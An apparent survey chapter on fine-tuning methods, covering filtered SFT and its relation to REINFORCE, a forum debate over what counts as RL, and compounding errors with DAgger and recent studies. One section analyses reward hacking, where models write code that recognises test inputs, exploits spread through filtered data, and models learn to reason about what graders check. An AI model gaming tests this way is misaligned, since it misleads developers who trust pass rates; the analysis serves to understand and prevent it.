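These methods can also be described in supervised learning terms, without a reward. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* describes DFT and its relatives as multiplying each stored token's loss by a non-negative weight, which is always 1 in SFT and either 0 or 1 in data filtering. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the same methods, including iw-SFT, by the next-token distribution that each one trains towards. These descriptions make some possible changes to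 the methods easier to see. *PriFT* (2026), for example, takes its weights from a frozen copy of the original model. Hu, Zhou and colleagues show that frozen weights give training a fixed target, proportional to the data's distribution times the frozen model's, so the sharpening does not continue indefinitely. Their method also gives the frozen copy the correct final answer, which puts more weight on tokens that help to predict that answer.

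The RL view correctly predicts that DFT struggles with unfamiliar facts and puzzles. A model trained with RL can learn only from successes that it sometimes produces, so it learns almost nothing about an answer to which it gives a probability of 0.0001. DFT has the same weakness because it multiplies the loss by that probability. Ordinary SFT pushes such a token's logit up with a nearly maximal gradient, because the training data supplies the answer even if the model would never have produced it.

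## Fine-tuning on outputs that a reward has selected

A reward can shape a model through SFT without appearing in the loss. In filtered SFT, developers have a model answer a set of prompts, score the answers, discard those with low scores, and train on the rest as if they were human demonstrations. This is the hardest case to classify as SFT or off-policy RL, because the training program receives only example answers, but developers used a reward to choose them.

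### Sample, score, keep, train

One round might go as follows:

1. The model writes ten answers to each of 1,000 arithmetic problems, which gives 10,000 answers.
2. A program compares each final number with the correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0.
3. The developers delete every answer that scored 0. If the model is right 20% of the time, about 2,000 answers remain.
4. They train the model on those 2,000 answers with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

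They can stop there, or have the new model answer the problems again and repeat the procedure.

The rule for keeping answers affects how many training examples come from each problem. If developers sample ten answers per problem and keep all that pass, a problem the model solves 90% of the time yields about nine examples, while one it solves 10% of the time yields about one. Keeping only one passing answer per problem gives each solved problem equal weight. Under either rule, a problem the model never solves yields no examples.

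The names of the variants overlap. Rejection sampling is the selection step, in which developers draw many answers and keep only some. Expert iteration usually means repeated rounds of selection and fine-tuning. The term comes from game-playing programs, in which a slow search finds better moves than a network would choose alone and the network learns to imitate them. For a language model, sampling and filtering replace the search. Reward-weighted regression keeps all the answers and multiplies each one's loss by its reward, so an answer that scores 0.5 counts half as much as one that scores 1. If every score is 0 or 1, this is the same as deleting the failures.

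Wang and colleagues place several language-model methods in this family, including the rejection sampling that Meta used for Llama 2. STaR trains on reasoning that led to a correct answer, RAFT selects outputs by ranking their rewards, and ReST-EM uses pass-or-fail feedback. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) calls its version "Supervised Iterative Learning from Human Feedback", replacing the "reinforcement" in RL from human feedback with "supervised iterative".

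### The same direction as REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. The current model writes $N$ answers, and the update is the average of their SFT steps, each multiplied by its reward. If the rewards are 0 or 1 and $K$ answers score 1, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{K}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\, r_i = 1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

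The right side is $K/N$ times the average SFT step on the answers that passed. Filtered SFT on fresh samples therefore moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, but further.

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only B is correct. Ten samples contain seven As, two Bs and one C. Filtered SFT pushes the three logits by $(-0.7, 0.8, -0.1)$. REINFORCE pushes them in the same direction but one fifth as far, by $(-0.14, 0.16, -0.02)$, so multiplying its learning rate by five would remove the difference.

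Here, a program measured the reward and the model wrote the answers. The derivation therefore doesn't need to assume that the stored answer earned a reward of 1, or cancel the effect of sampling from the model, as the derivations for ordinary SFT did. With fresh samples, leaving out the failures doesn't change the expected update either, because using a baseline that penalises them would give the same update on average.

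The directions can differ if developers give every problem the same weight. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on one problem. REINFORCE follows the gradient of $p$, while the average SFT step on correct answers to that problem is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \mid \text{correct}\right] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p.$$

An improvement from 1% to 2% then counts as much as one from 50% to 100%. This is still a policy gradient, but for an objective that gives more weight to hard problems.

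### Relaxing the conditions

The equivalence requires new samples from the current model at every step, and developers rarely generate them that often. Suppose the model takes 100 steps on one batch before it writes new answers. Only the first step follows the policy gradient. Wang and colleagues show that, on average, all 100 steps satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = -Z\, \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\tilde{\pi} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right), \qquad \tilde{\pi}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, R(y)}{Z},$$

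where $Z$ is the old model's average reward. This is the forward KL divergence from ordinary SFT, so the model is imitating a fixed distribution, in this case an improved version of its older self. What disappears is the link between each step and the reward that the current model earns. If two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5 start out equally likely, the target gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and then stops rising until new samples arrive.

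If the procedure runs for only one round, it collects no new samples once training begins. It is then a simple kind of offline RL in which the behaviour policy is the starting model. The training data cannot contain the mistakes that the improved model makes, or the correct answers that only the improved model would find.

If another model writes the answers, even the first step is not a policy gradient for the learner. The learner is trained to match the other model's distribution, restricted to answers that pass, and it trains on prefixes the other model wrote. This can help because a model that never solves a problem gains nothing from filtering its own attempts but can learn from a stronger model's solution.

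Finally, if human experts write the answers and nobody scores them, there is no reward either. The model then imitates the experts' right and wrong answers in the proportions in which they occur.

| Training data | Did a reward select them? | Which steps follow the policy gradient? | Who wrote the prefixes? | Do new data reflect what the model has learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's filtered answers, fresh at every step | Yes | All | The current model | Yes |
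| The same, refreshed after each round | Yes | The first of each round | A slightly older version | Yes, with a delay |
| One round of the model's filtered answers | Yes | The first | The starting version | No |
| Filtered answers from another model | Yes | None | The other model | No |
| Human demonstrations without scores | No | None | The human experts | No |

None of these procedures includes a value estimate or identifies which early tokens led to a success. Qin and Springenberg's lower bound on expected reward is informative in every row except the last, where the bound's reward is only assumed.

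### Two rounds with good and bad graders

If training matches the filtered data exactly, each answer's new probability is its old probability times its reward, divided by the average reward. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the grader always gives right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. After one round, the probability of a right answer is $0.2 \times 1 / 0.2 = 1$. In the second round, every answer passes, so the filtered data have the same distribution as the model's output and training changes nothing. In practice, a model fits the data imperfectly and must also answer new problems, so later rounds can still help.

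Now suppose the grader passes every right answer and a random 25% of the wrong ones. Right answers make up 20% of the first batch, and wrong answers that pass make up another 20%, so half of the filtered data are wrong. The second batch is 50% right, and wrong answers that pass make up 12.5% of it, so 80% of the filtered data are right. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by four, so a third round would bring the model to 94% right answers.

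The outcome is different if the grader always makes the same mistake. Suppose a quarter of the model's wrong answers are of one kind that always passes, and the rest fail. The first round has the same result as before. In the second round everything the model writes passes, and its accuracy stays at 50% however many rounds follow.

| Grader | Right at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
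|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Passes each wrong answer with a 25% chance | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Always passes one kind, a quarter of the wrong answers | 20% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the pass rate rises from 40% to 100%. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would think the model had mastered the task.

### Taking S steps on each batch

In practice, training takes $S$ steps on each batch and usually stops before the model matches it. The convergence proof by Wang and colleagues covers this case, provided that every action has an average reward above zero and one action is strictly the best. The grader that errs at random satisfies both conditions. The perfect grader fails the first condition because wrong answers get zero reward, although exact matching solves that case in one round. The grader with a consistent blind spot fails the second condition because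 the mistake it accepts scores as well as a right answer.

How often new samples are drawn matters mainly at the beginning. After an initial phase whose length depends on $S$, the gap between the model's expected reward and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ for any $S$, where $T$ is the total number of gradient steps. In a simulation with 100 actions and a model that already chose the best one 90% of the time, the curves for different values of $S$ nearly coincided. With a weaker starting model and larger steps, runs with a large $S$ lagged at first and then caught up.

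One of their simulations shows why fresh samples can slow learning when the best action is rare. Three actions have average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89, and starting probabilities of 0.05%, 10% and 89.95%. The on-policy push on an action's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the model's average reward, here 0.891. The push is about 0.00005 for the best action and 0.00089 for the second-best, so the second-best pulls ahead and the best becomes rarer still. Matching the reward-weighted data exactly would instead multiply the best action's probability by 1.12 and the second-best's by 1.01 in each round, making the best action the most likely after about 65 rounds.

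A larger simulation had the same pattern. The best action earned a reward of 1, the second-best 0.7 and all the others 0.3. With on-policy training, the model's reward rose quickly, then stalled for a long time at the level of the second-best action. With 512 steps per batch, it rose steadily until it was close to the maximum.

These results assume unlimited samples, but a finite batch can miss rare answers. With 1,000 samples, an answer with a probability of 0.05% fails to appear 61% of the time. If a model then matched its filtered data exactly, it would never write that answer again. The advantage of long rounds may therefore shrink or vanish with realistic batches, and the researchers leave open which of their findings apply to language models.

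### A dispute over what counts as RL

In early 2023, commenters on a forum post called *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued about whether filtered SFT is RL. The argument began with two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to one commenter, OpenAI had apparently trained the first by SFT on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, a method it called FeedME, and the second with PPO against a reward model. The commenter noted that some people use "RL from human feedback" only for the PPO method, while others use it for both.

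When someone replied that FeedME was only supervised training, the participant answered that SFT on highly rated outputs is a type of RL. A critic found this odd, because SFT has no credit assignment over time and so does not train a model to aim for high-reward states. The participant then narrowed the claim to exclude SFT on human expert demonstrations. It now covered only having a model produce rollouts, labelling them with rewards, training the model to imitate the best ones, and repeating. This process does steer the model towards high reward, and the participant compared it to the online decision transformer, which researchers usually class as RL.

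The critic answered that two features separate RL from imitation. The first is efficient credit assignment, which means that a reward in some state makes the policy more likely to reach that state by any route, not only the one it took. The second is convergence on the policy with the highest expected reward, so small differences in reward can produce large differences in behaviour. Q-learning has both. The critic rated online REINFORCE "like 75% RL" because it converges but assigns credit crudely.

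The critic thought that what filtered SFT converges to depends on how answers are rated. If every sufficiently good answer gets the same rating, the model will never do better than a typical answer with that rating, and the procedure resembles DAgger, which people do not call RL. If better answers are always more likely to get a high rating, repeated training eventually leaves only the best answers.

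At least for problems with one action per answer, the later theory supports this second prediction, that a small difference in reward leads to a large difference in behaviour. Suppose one answer passes 60% of the time and another 57%. Exact matching multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 60/57, or about 1.05, in each round, so after 100 rounds those odds have grown by a factor of about 170.

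When every answer that meets a pass mark earns a reward of 1, fine-tuning on those answers does not teach a model to prefer the best of them. REINFORCE has the same limit if it receives the same rewards, which weakens the objection to fine-tuning. The limit comes from the reward, and a different selection rule can remove it. Suppose a model's answers are equally likely to deserve 7 or 10 out of 10. With a pass mark of 7, every answer passes and the average stays at 8.5. If developers instead sample two answers, keep the better one, and train the model to match the distribution of kept answers exactly, the average rises to 9.25 after one round and 9.81 after two.

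The defender at first saw no difference in credit assignment between Q-learning and the other methods, but conceded that there was one after the critic described how Q-learning can join parts of different logged paths, which REINFORCE and SFT cannot do. The critic was unsure how much this mattered in complex environments, and wondered whether using credit assignment as a criterion only picked out the RL algorithms that work on offline data. Joining paths matters less for text than usual, because different prefixes never lead to the same state. A strict credit assignment requirement would also exclude GRPO, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

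The critic concluded that people should mostly judge three traits separately: whether training is online, whether it assigns credit state by state, and whether it converges to a sharp optimum. The critic would still definitely count anything with state-by-state credit assignment as RL. Repeated filtered SFT is online, lacks state-by-state credit assignment, and converges on the best answer if the selection rule favours that answer. REINFORCE has the same profile, so it is hard to call one RL and not the other. A single round of filtered SFT is not online, and SFT on unscored demonstrations has none of the three traits.

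The two OpenAI models offer only weak evidence about how much the choice of method matters in practice. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* cited head-to-head comparisons in which the PPO model had a real but modest advantage. But OpenAI may have changed more than the fine-tuning method between the two models, and other commenters suggested that the pretraining data differed.

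### How a grader's faults reach the model

An exploit is an answer that gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted. Suppose a model has to write a function, and a program grades it by running a few tests. The model writes a correct function 15% of the time. Another 5% of the time, it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The other 80% of its answers fail. If we keep only the answers that pass, exploits make up a quarter of the training data. The SFT loss contains no reward, and training raises the probability of each stored token in the same way whether the code is correct or an exploit. A model that matches these data therefore produces exploits 25% of the time, up from 5%.

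Difficult tasks make this worse. If a model solves a problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and finds an exploit once in 100, then 91% of the answers that pass are exploits. Developers who keep one answer per problem, to give hard problems more weight, also give more weight to the problems where cheating is most common.

Repeated rounds can turn a small flaw in the grader into a large one. The model in the earlier example is right 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that always passes another 20% of the time. If the grader also rejects 10% of right answers, perhaps because it cannot read their format, and each round of fine-tuning exactly matches the distribution of selected outputs, accuracy rises to 47% after one round because the other wrong answers disappear. It then falls a little every round, reaching 11% after twenty. The scores would not reveal this decline, because the pass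 rate rises from 38% at the start to 95% after one round and 99% after twenty.

Fine-tuning on another model's filtered answers passes on that model's exploits, including ones the learner would never have found itself. But with filtered SFT, the data is a fixed file that developers can inspect before training. In the programming example, a second check that caught 90% of the exploits would cut their share of the data from 25% to about 3%. This check has to fail in different cases from the first grader, because running the same tests again would catch nothing.

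So far, the model has only copied particular exploits. A more general worry is that RL could teach a model to seek high ratings for their own sake. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* predicted that models trained with RL from human feedback would probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if that meant harming the raters.

Filtered SFT could produce the same tendency even though its loss doesn't include the reward. Suppose 10% of a model's answers begin by working out what the grader will check, and these answers pass 60% of the time, against 30% for the rest. Answers that begin this way make up 18% of the filtered data after one round and 31% after two, and SFT trains the model to write this reasoning along with the answer. We can't tell from these numbers whether the model would apply the habit to a new grader with different preferences. Unscored human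 demonstrations don't create this pressure, because nobody selects them for passing a grader's checks.

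## Errors that build up when the model continues its own text

SFT trains a model only to continue text from the demonstrator, but in use the model has to continue its own text. After a mistake such as "7 times 7 is 47", the text so far may be unlike anything in the training data, so the next token is more likely to be wrong too. Language-model researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. It can make mistakes build up, which imitation-learning researchers call compounding error.

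SFT fully shares the problem of accumulating errors with behaviour cloning, because both use the same loss and take their prefixes from the same source. Offline RL also has this problem, since its logged answers come from another policy too, and its value estimates introduce another source of error. RL on the model's fresh rollouts avoids the problem. Researchers disagree about how much harm the accumulating errors do.

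### The quadratic worst case

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the losses of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that a run has $T$ steps, and that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the demonstrator visits. The chance that the clone leaves the demonstrator's path at some point is then at most $T\epsilon$. If every bad step costs one point and the clone never finds its way back, leaving the path costs at most $T$ points. The expected loss is therefore at most

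$$T\epsilon \times T = T^2\epsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a single mistake can spoil.

The true figure is lower, because a mistake halfway through a run can spoil only the second half. If the error rate is the same at every step and recovery is impossible, step $t$ is good only if the model has made no mistake so far, which has probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$. The expected number of bad steps is $\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right]$. With a 1% error rate this gives:

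| Steps | Bad steps with immediate recovery | Bad steps with no recovery | The bound $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of bad steps by ten if the model can recover from an error, and by about seventy if it can't. Without recovery, the growth slows after that because nearly every step is already bad.

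Errors do grow quadratically with output length in some tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each output from the one before. Similarly, when a model continues the pattern ABABAB, one slip makes every later letter wrong until another slip restores the pattern. With a 1% chance of a slip at each letter, about 29 of the first 100 letters are wrong on average.

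Yet each of those letters correctly follows the one before it, and is wrong only when compared with the original sequence. Similarly, if a model calls a character Anna where the reference story has Maria, every later "Anna" differs from the reference, but the story is no worse.

### Labels for the states that the learner reaches

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as a remedy. In its simplest form it works like this:

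1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. That policy performs the task itself, which takes it into states of its own making.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. A new policy trains on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

For example, if a model has written "7 times 7 is 47", the expert might begin a correction by supplying "no" as the next token. Ordinary SFT data contain such a continuation only if a demonstrator made the same mistake.

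DAgger guarantees a loss of at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states. The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate and a $u$ of 3, the bound is about 3 points. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. DAgger's benefit therefore depends on recoverability, meaning that a competent expert could repair the damage with little added loss.

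Some errors in text are much easier to recover from than others. A writer who takes over after "47" can correct it in a few words, but it is too late once the answer has gone to the user, or once a model running commands has deleted the only copy of a file. Some theories rule out recovery. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption suits comparison with a fixed reference better than it suits a model that can go back and correct its working.

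Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, one of them a kart race on a track that floats in space. A simple controller learned to steer from a human player's laps. More laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger and the same amount of data per round, the controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

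In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles, where it had no examples to follow. DAgger included those positions in its training data, so the policy learned to get free.

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It trains a system that finds a chain of passages to answer a question, adding each passage to the next search query. A wrong passage therefore stays in the query for every later search. The training data already list the passages that each question needs, so they can serve as the expert in any state the system reaches, without extra labeling.

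Most writing tasks have no such list, and a correction may have to change more than one action. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) trains small models to operate websites. At each step the model writes its reasoning, a plan, notes for later and the click itself. Correcting only the click would leave a mistaken plan in the text that guides the next steps. A teacher model therefore finds the earliest mistake in a failed run and rewrites the student's whole response from that step onward.

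The rewritten steps start from pages the student visited, but the teacher's wording is still unlike the student's own. On unmodified corrections, the click that repaired the failure accounted for only a few percent of the SFT loss, and most of the rest came from the surrounding reasoning. Ishmam and Marino had the teacher imitate the student's style and gave more weight to reasoning that helped predict the right click. The resulting models scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than alternatives such as behaviour cloning. Some of those alternatives also used a teacher's edits, so training on the student's own states does not explain the whole gain.

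### Why longer outputs need not do worse

The quadratic calculation assumes a fixed error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead calculate how much reward a clone loses after training on a fixed number $n$ of complete demonstrations. This is closer to a developer's situation, and the result is much more favourable to SFT.

They count runs that contain any mistake instead of counting mistaken steps. Suppose the expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with it at least once during a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the clone chooses the actions, because the two visit identical states until they first disagree. A run without a disagreement earns what the expert would earn, and any other run loses at most $R$, the largest possible total reward. Writing $J$ for expected reward,

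$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le R\rho.$$

The number of steps does not appear, because the bound already treats a run as a total loss after its first mistake. It remains to show that $\rho$ is small. Minimising the logarithmic loss finds the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the model can represent, and the expert is one of them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

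$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies and $\delta$ at 1%, about 1,530 demonstrations guarantee a loss below a tenth of $R$, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand.

This doesn't contradict the quadratic calculation. Suppose there are enough demonstrations for the clone to finish 95% of runs without a mistake, whatever their length. The error rate per step is then about 0.5% for 10-step runs and 0.05% for 100-step runs, because longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from. If each answer gets a single score of 0 or 1, the loss is at most 0.05 at either length. If every step is worth a point, the loss is at most 0.5 points over 10 steps and 5 over 100, so it grows linearly.

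The result holds only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with length, and the loss when each step is worth one point is again quadratic in length. DAgger can then do better than cloning, as the older theory predicted.

When a policy shares parameters across steps, no method that queries the expert online can improve on cloning's worst-case guarantee, even if each mistake loses only one point of reward. Foster and colleagues show this with a problem that has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Every method loses reward on it in proportion to $H/n$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $n$ is the number of training episodes, even if it can query the expert in any state it reaches.

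An online expert can still help on some problems. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the right second action is easy to learn. A policy trained by behavior cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn how to correct the mistake. In another example, asking the expert what to do in a state it never visits would reveal which policy it follows. Only a learner that deliberately visits that state can benefit, and standard DAgger does not deliberately visit it.

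### Tests of the theory, and experts who vary

Foster and colleagues tested these predictions with clones that had the same network architecture as the expert, so the clones could always represent the expert's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward stayed about the same at every run length. In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, the clone's loss hardly changed between runs of 50 and 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, the loss fell slightly as runs got longer, perhaps because longer runs supply more data.

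In their language experiment, a small GPT-2 model learned to complete strings of brackets, such as closing "([" with "])", and another copied it. The result was less favourable, because with the number of demonstrations fixed, the copy lost more reward on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, so that imitating the expert requires a more complex network. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, rose with length, which fits their theory but does not rule out compounding errors. Ordinary writing probably resembles the bracket task more than walking, because a longer proof or program usually has more to keep track of.

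The guarantee is also weaker when the expert's choices vary. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\,\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's own random choices affect the reward still to come. Halving the first term takes four times as many demonstrations, while halving the loss of a clone with a deterministic expert takes only twice as many. If an answer gets one score, $\sigma^2$ has a fixed limit and length still does not matter. If every step earns a point, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $H^2$, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the length. Querying the expert online does not remove this worst case either. The growth is linear if no single choice can change the total by more than a fixed amount.

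### Which conditions language models meet

SFT meets two of the conditions because it minimises the logarithmic loss and a transformer shares its parameters across positions. Whether total reward grows with length depends on the task. It usually doesn't in mathematics, where an answer gets one mark however long the working is, but it may in a long report, where a reader might count every false statement.

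Human demonstrators are not deterministic, but this may matter less than it seems, because choosing between two phrasings that lead to equally good answers adds nothing to $\sigma^2$. When every demonstration earns full marks, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the faster rate returns, up to a logarithmic factor. Filtering demonstrations for correctness therefore removes bad examples and also reduces the number needed to imitate the remaining ones well.

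The condition most open to doubt is that the model can represent the demonstrator. A model with 4 billion parameters may be unable to reproduce a teacher many times its size, however many answers it trains on. If the closest policy it can represent still disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, the basic version of cloning, which counts disagreements, can lose up to about $RH\varepsilon$ in reward, a bound that again grows with length. The logarithmic loss keeps its length-free guarantee only under a stricter measure of how closely the model can match whole trajectories, and that match may itself get worse as texts get longer.

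The bounds are also of little use for actual language models. If each possible setting of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, the formula for deterministic experts gives nearly 900 billion as the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a loss below a tenth of $R$. The theory shows that compounding is not an inevitable result of SFT, but how much occurs in practice has to be measured.

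### Measuring the drift

Earlier measurements did not settle how much exposure bias matters. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) summarises a dispute in which Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation when the subject matter changed, while Schmidt (2019) questioned how large the effect was in open-ended writing. Arora and co-workers (2022) later treated exposure bias as compounding error, as the term is used in imitation learning.

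Accumulating error is hard to measure because a model's predictions also depend on which correct solution it is continuing. Two correct solutions to the same problem drift apart in wording and method, and a perfect student would make different predictions after each. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, compared a student model's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's reasoning. The gap widened as the text got longer, which they interpret as accumulating error. However, the teacher's own predictions showed the same widening gap between the two kinds of text.

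They take this as a sign that teachers, too, give poor guidance after a student's mistakes, which would weaken any method that relies on expert labels in states the learner reaches. Their remedy goes back to the last sound step before asking the teacher to continue, and it improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. That improvement supports their concern about teachers better than the widening gap does.

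Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, avoid the problem by comparing whole distributions. Their 78.5-million-parameter model predicts orders for Google's shares, written as tokens, with the same next-token loss as SFT. They had it generate 500 messages, or 13,000 tokens, from each of 4,096 real starting points, and compared the distribution of generated tokens with that of real ones at every position. The divergence grew 3.1-fold from the first 25 messages to the last 25. The divergence between two sets of real data stayed flat, so length alone did not cause the growth.

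Extra pretraining on unseen data left the rate at which errors accumulated about the same. The researchers then trained a second network to distinguish generated messages from real ones, and changed the model so that its rollouts scored better. This cut the error growth to 2.3-fold, although the model's loss on real prefixes rose by 0.1%. The loss on the demonstrator's prefixes therefore did not reflect the improvement in the model's own rollouts.

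Their results also include an error that can compound. If the gap between buying and selling prices in the generated market is slightly too wide, it changes which orders can trade immediately. This changes the next message, which can widen the gap further. The added training made this feature 34% worse because the network that evaluated the rollouts received the messages but not the standing orders.

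These figures are good evidence of compounding in one model, but they may not carry over to text. The market model is very small by current standards, and its program sampled only from the 50 most likely values for each token, which could cause some drift even in an otherwise accurate model. A 3.1-fold increase is also far less severe than the near-total failure in the worst case.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

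Even a constant error rate makes long tasks hard if a single error counts as failure. A model that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. At 99% per step it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate is constant.

In one experiment, models received a dictionary of common words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first group tested, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation continued.

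To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with histories containing a chosen share of errors. They judged each new answer by whether it correctly updated the previous total, so an old error did not automatically make the next answer wrong. If the history said 40, adding 7 should give 47 even if the true total was 50. With a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

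Larger models coped better with long histories, but not with errors in them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as errors increased. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) also attributes a growing tendency to hallucinate to models conditioning on their own output, and according to its full title, hallucinations "snowball faster" in bigger models.

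Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no self-conditioning in this test, even when every previous answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. But the test also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning did not refer to previous answers. Removing earlier turns from the history also reduced self-conditioning in models that do not reason, so the result does not show that RL was responsible.

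Reasoning models can still become less accurate when a task shows them a mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 such models problems together with incorrect draft solutions, and told them to check each draft before solving the problem again. The table gives accuracy in percent on selected problems from AIME 2024 and on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24.

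| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.75 | 88.13 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 83.75 | 67.50 | 79.54 | 56.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.00 | 41.25 | 78.48 | 43.40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88 | 17.50 | 78.30 | 41.61 |

The AIME figures come from only ten problems, with 16 attempts at each, but the Game of 24 figures cover 653 puzzles. On the puzzles, solutions written after a wrong draft were also closer to it in structure than solutions written without one. Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not generally restore its accuracy. When models worked this out themselves, the Nemotron models recovered but GPT-OSS-20B did not.

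Many of these drafts came from other models, so most of the experiment measures sensitivity to errors in general. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own previous attempt. Accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts raised it, which suggests that a weak model can do better by starting again than by continuing from its own text.

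The results for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models suggest that stronger models are less affected by the drafts. Their scores on competition mathematics mostly fell by a few percentage points or less, and sometimes rose. The two studies found opposite results for Qwen3 models, probably because the models could ignore their earlier answers in the adding task but had to examine the drafts in this one.

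### When a model treats its own words as evidence

A model can get worse after an error because it imitates its training text accurately. Suppose careful authors make a slip in 1% of lines and careless authors in 20%. A model is continuing text that looks careful, and it assigns only a 1% probability to the author being careless. Each slip multiplies the odds that the author is careless by 20. The probability of a careless author is about 17% after one slip and about 80% after two, ignoring the small correction for good lines in between. If the model predicts accurately, the probability it assigns to a slip in each following line is then 16%, compared with 1.2% at the start.

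Inferring from a mistake that the author is careless is sound when someone else wrote the text. It also would not raise the average error rate of an exact clone, because the clone would produce careful and careless texts in the same proportions as its data. The inference fails when a model makes a mistake because of its own limitations, such as weak arithmetic. The mistake is then not evidence of how careful the author is, but the model continues as if it were.

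*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses this fault more generally and calls it an auto-suggestive delusion. A model trained to predict someone else's actions treats its own actions as further evidence about what that person knew.

For example, a model might be trained to imitate the records of a technician who looks after two servers. Each server is equally likely to be the faulty one, and the technician always knows which it is, but the records don't include how. Every record of restarting server A therefore comes from a day when A was faulty, and the same holds for B. Without the technician's information, the model restarts A half the time. After writing "restart A", it predicts with certainty that A was faulty, because that was always true in its training data, even though the true probability is still 50%.

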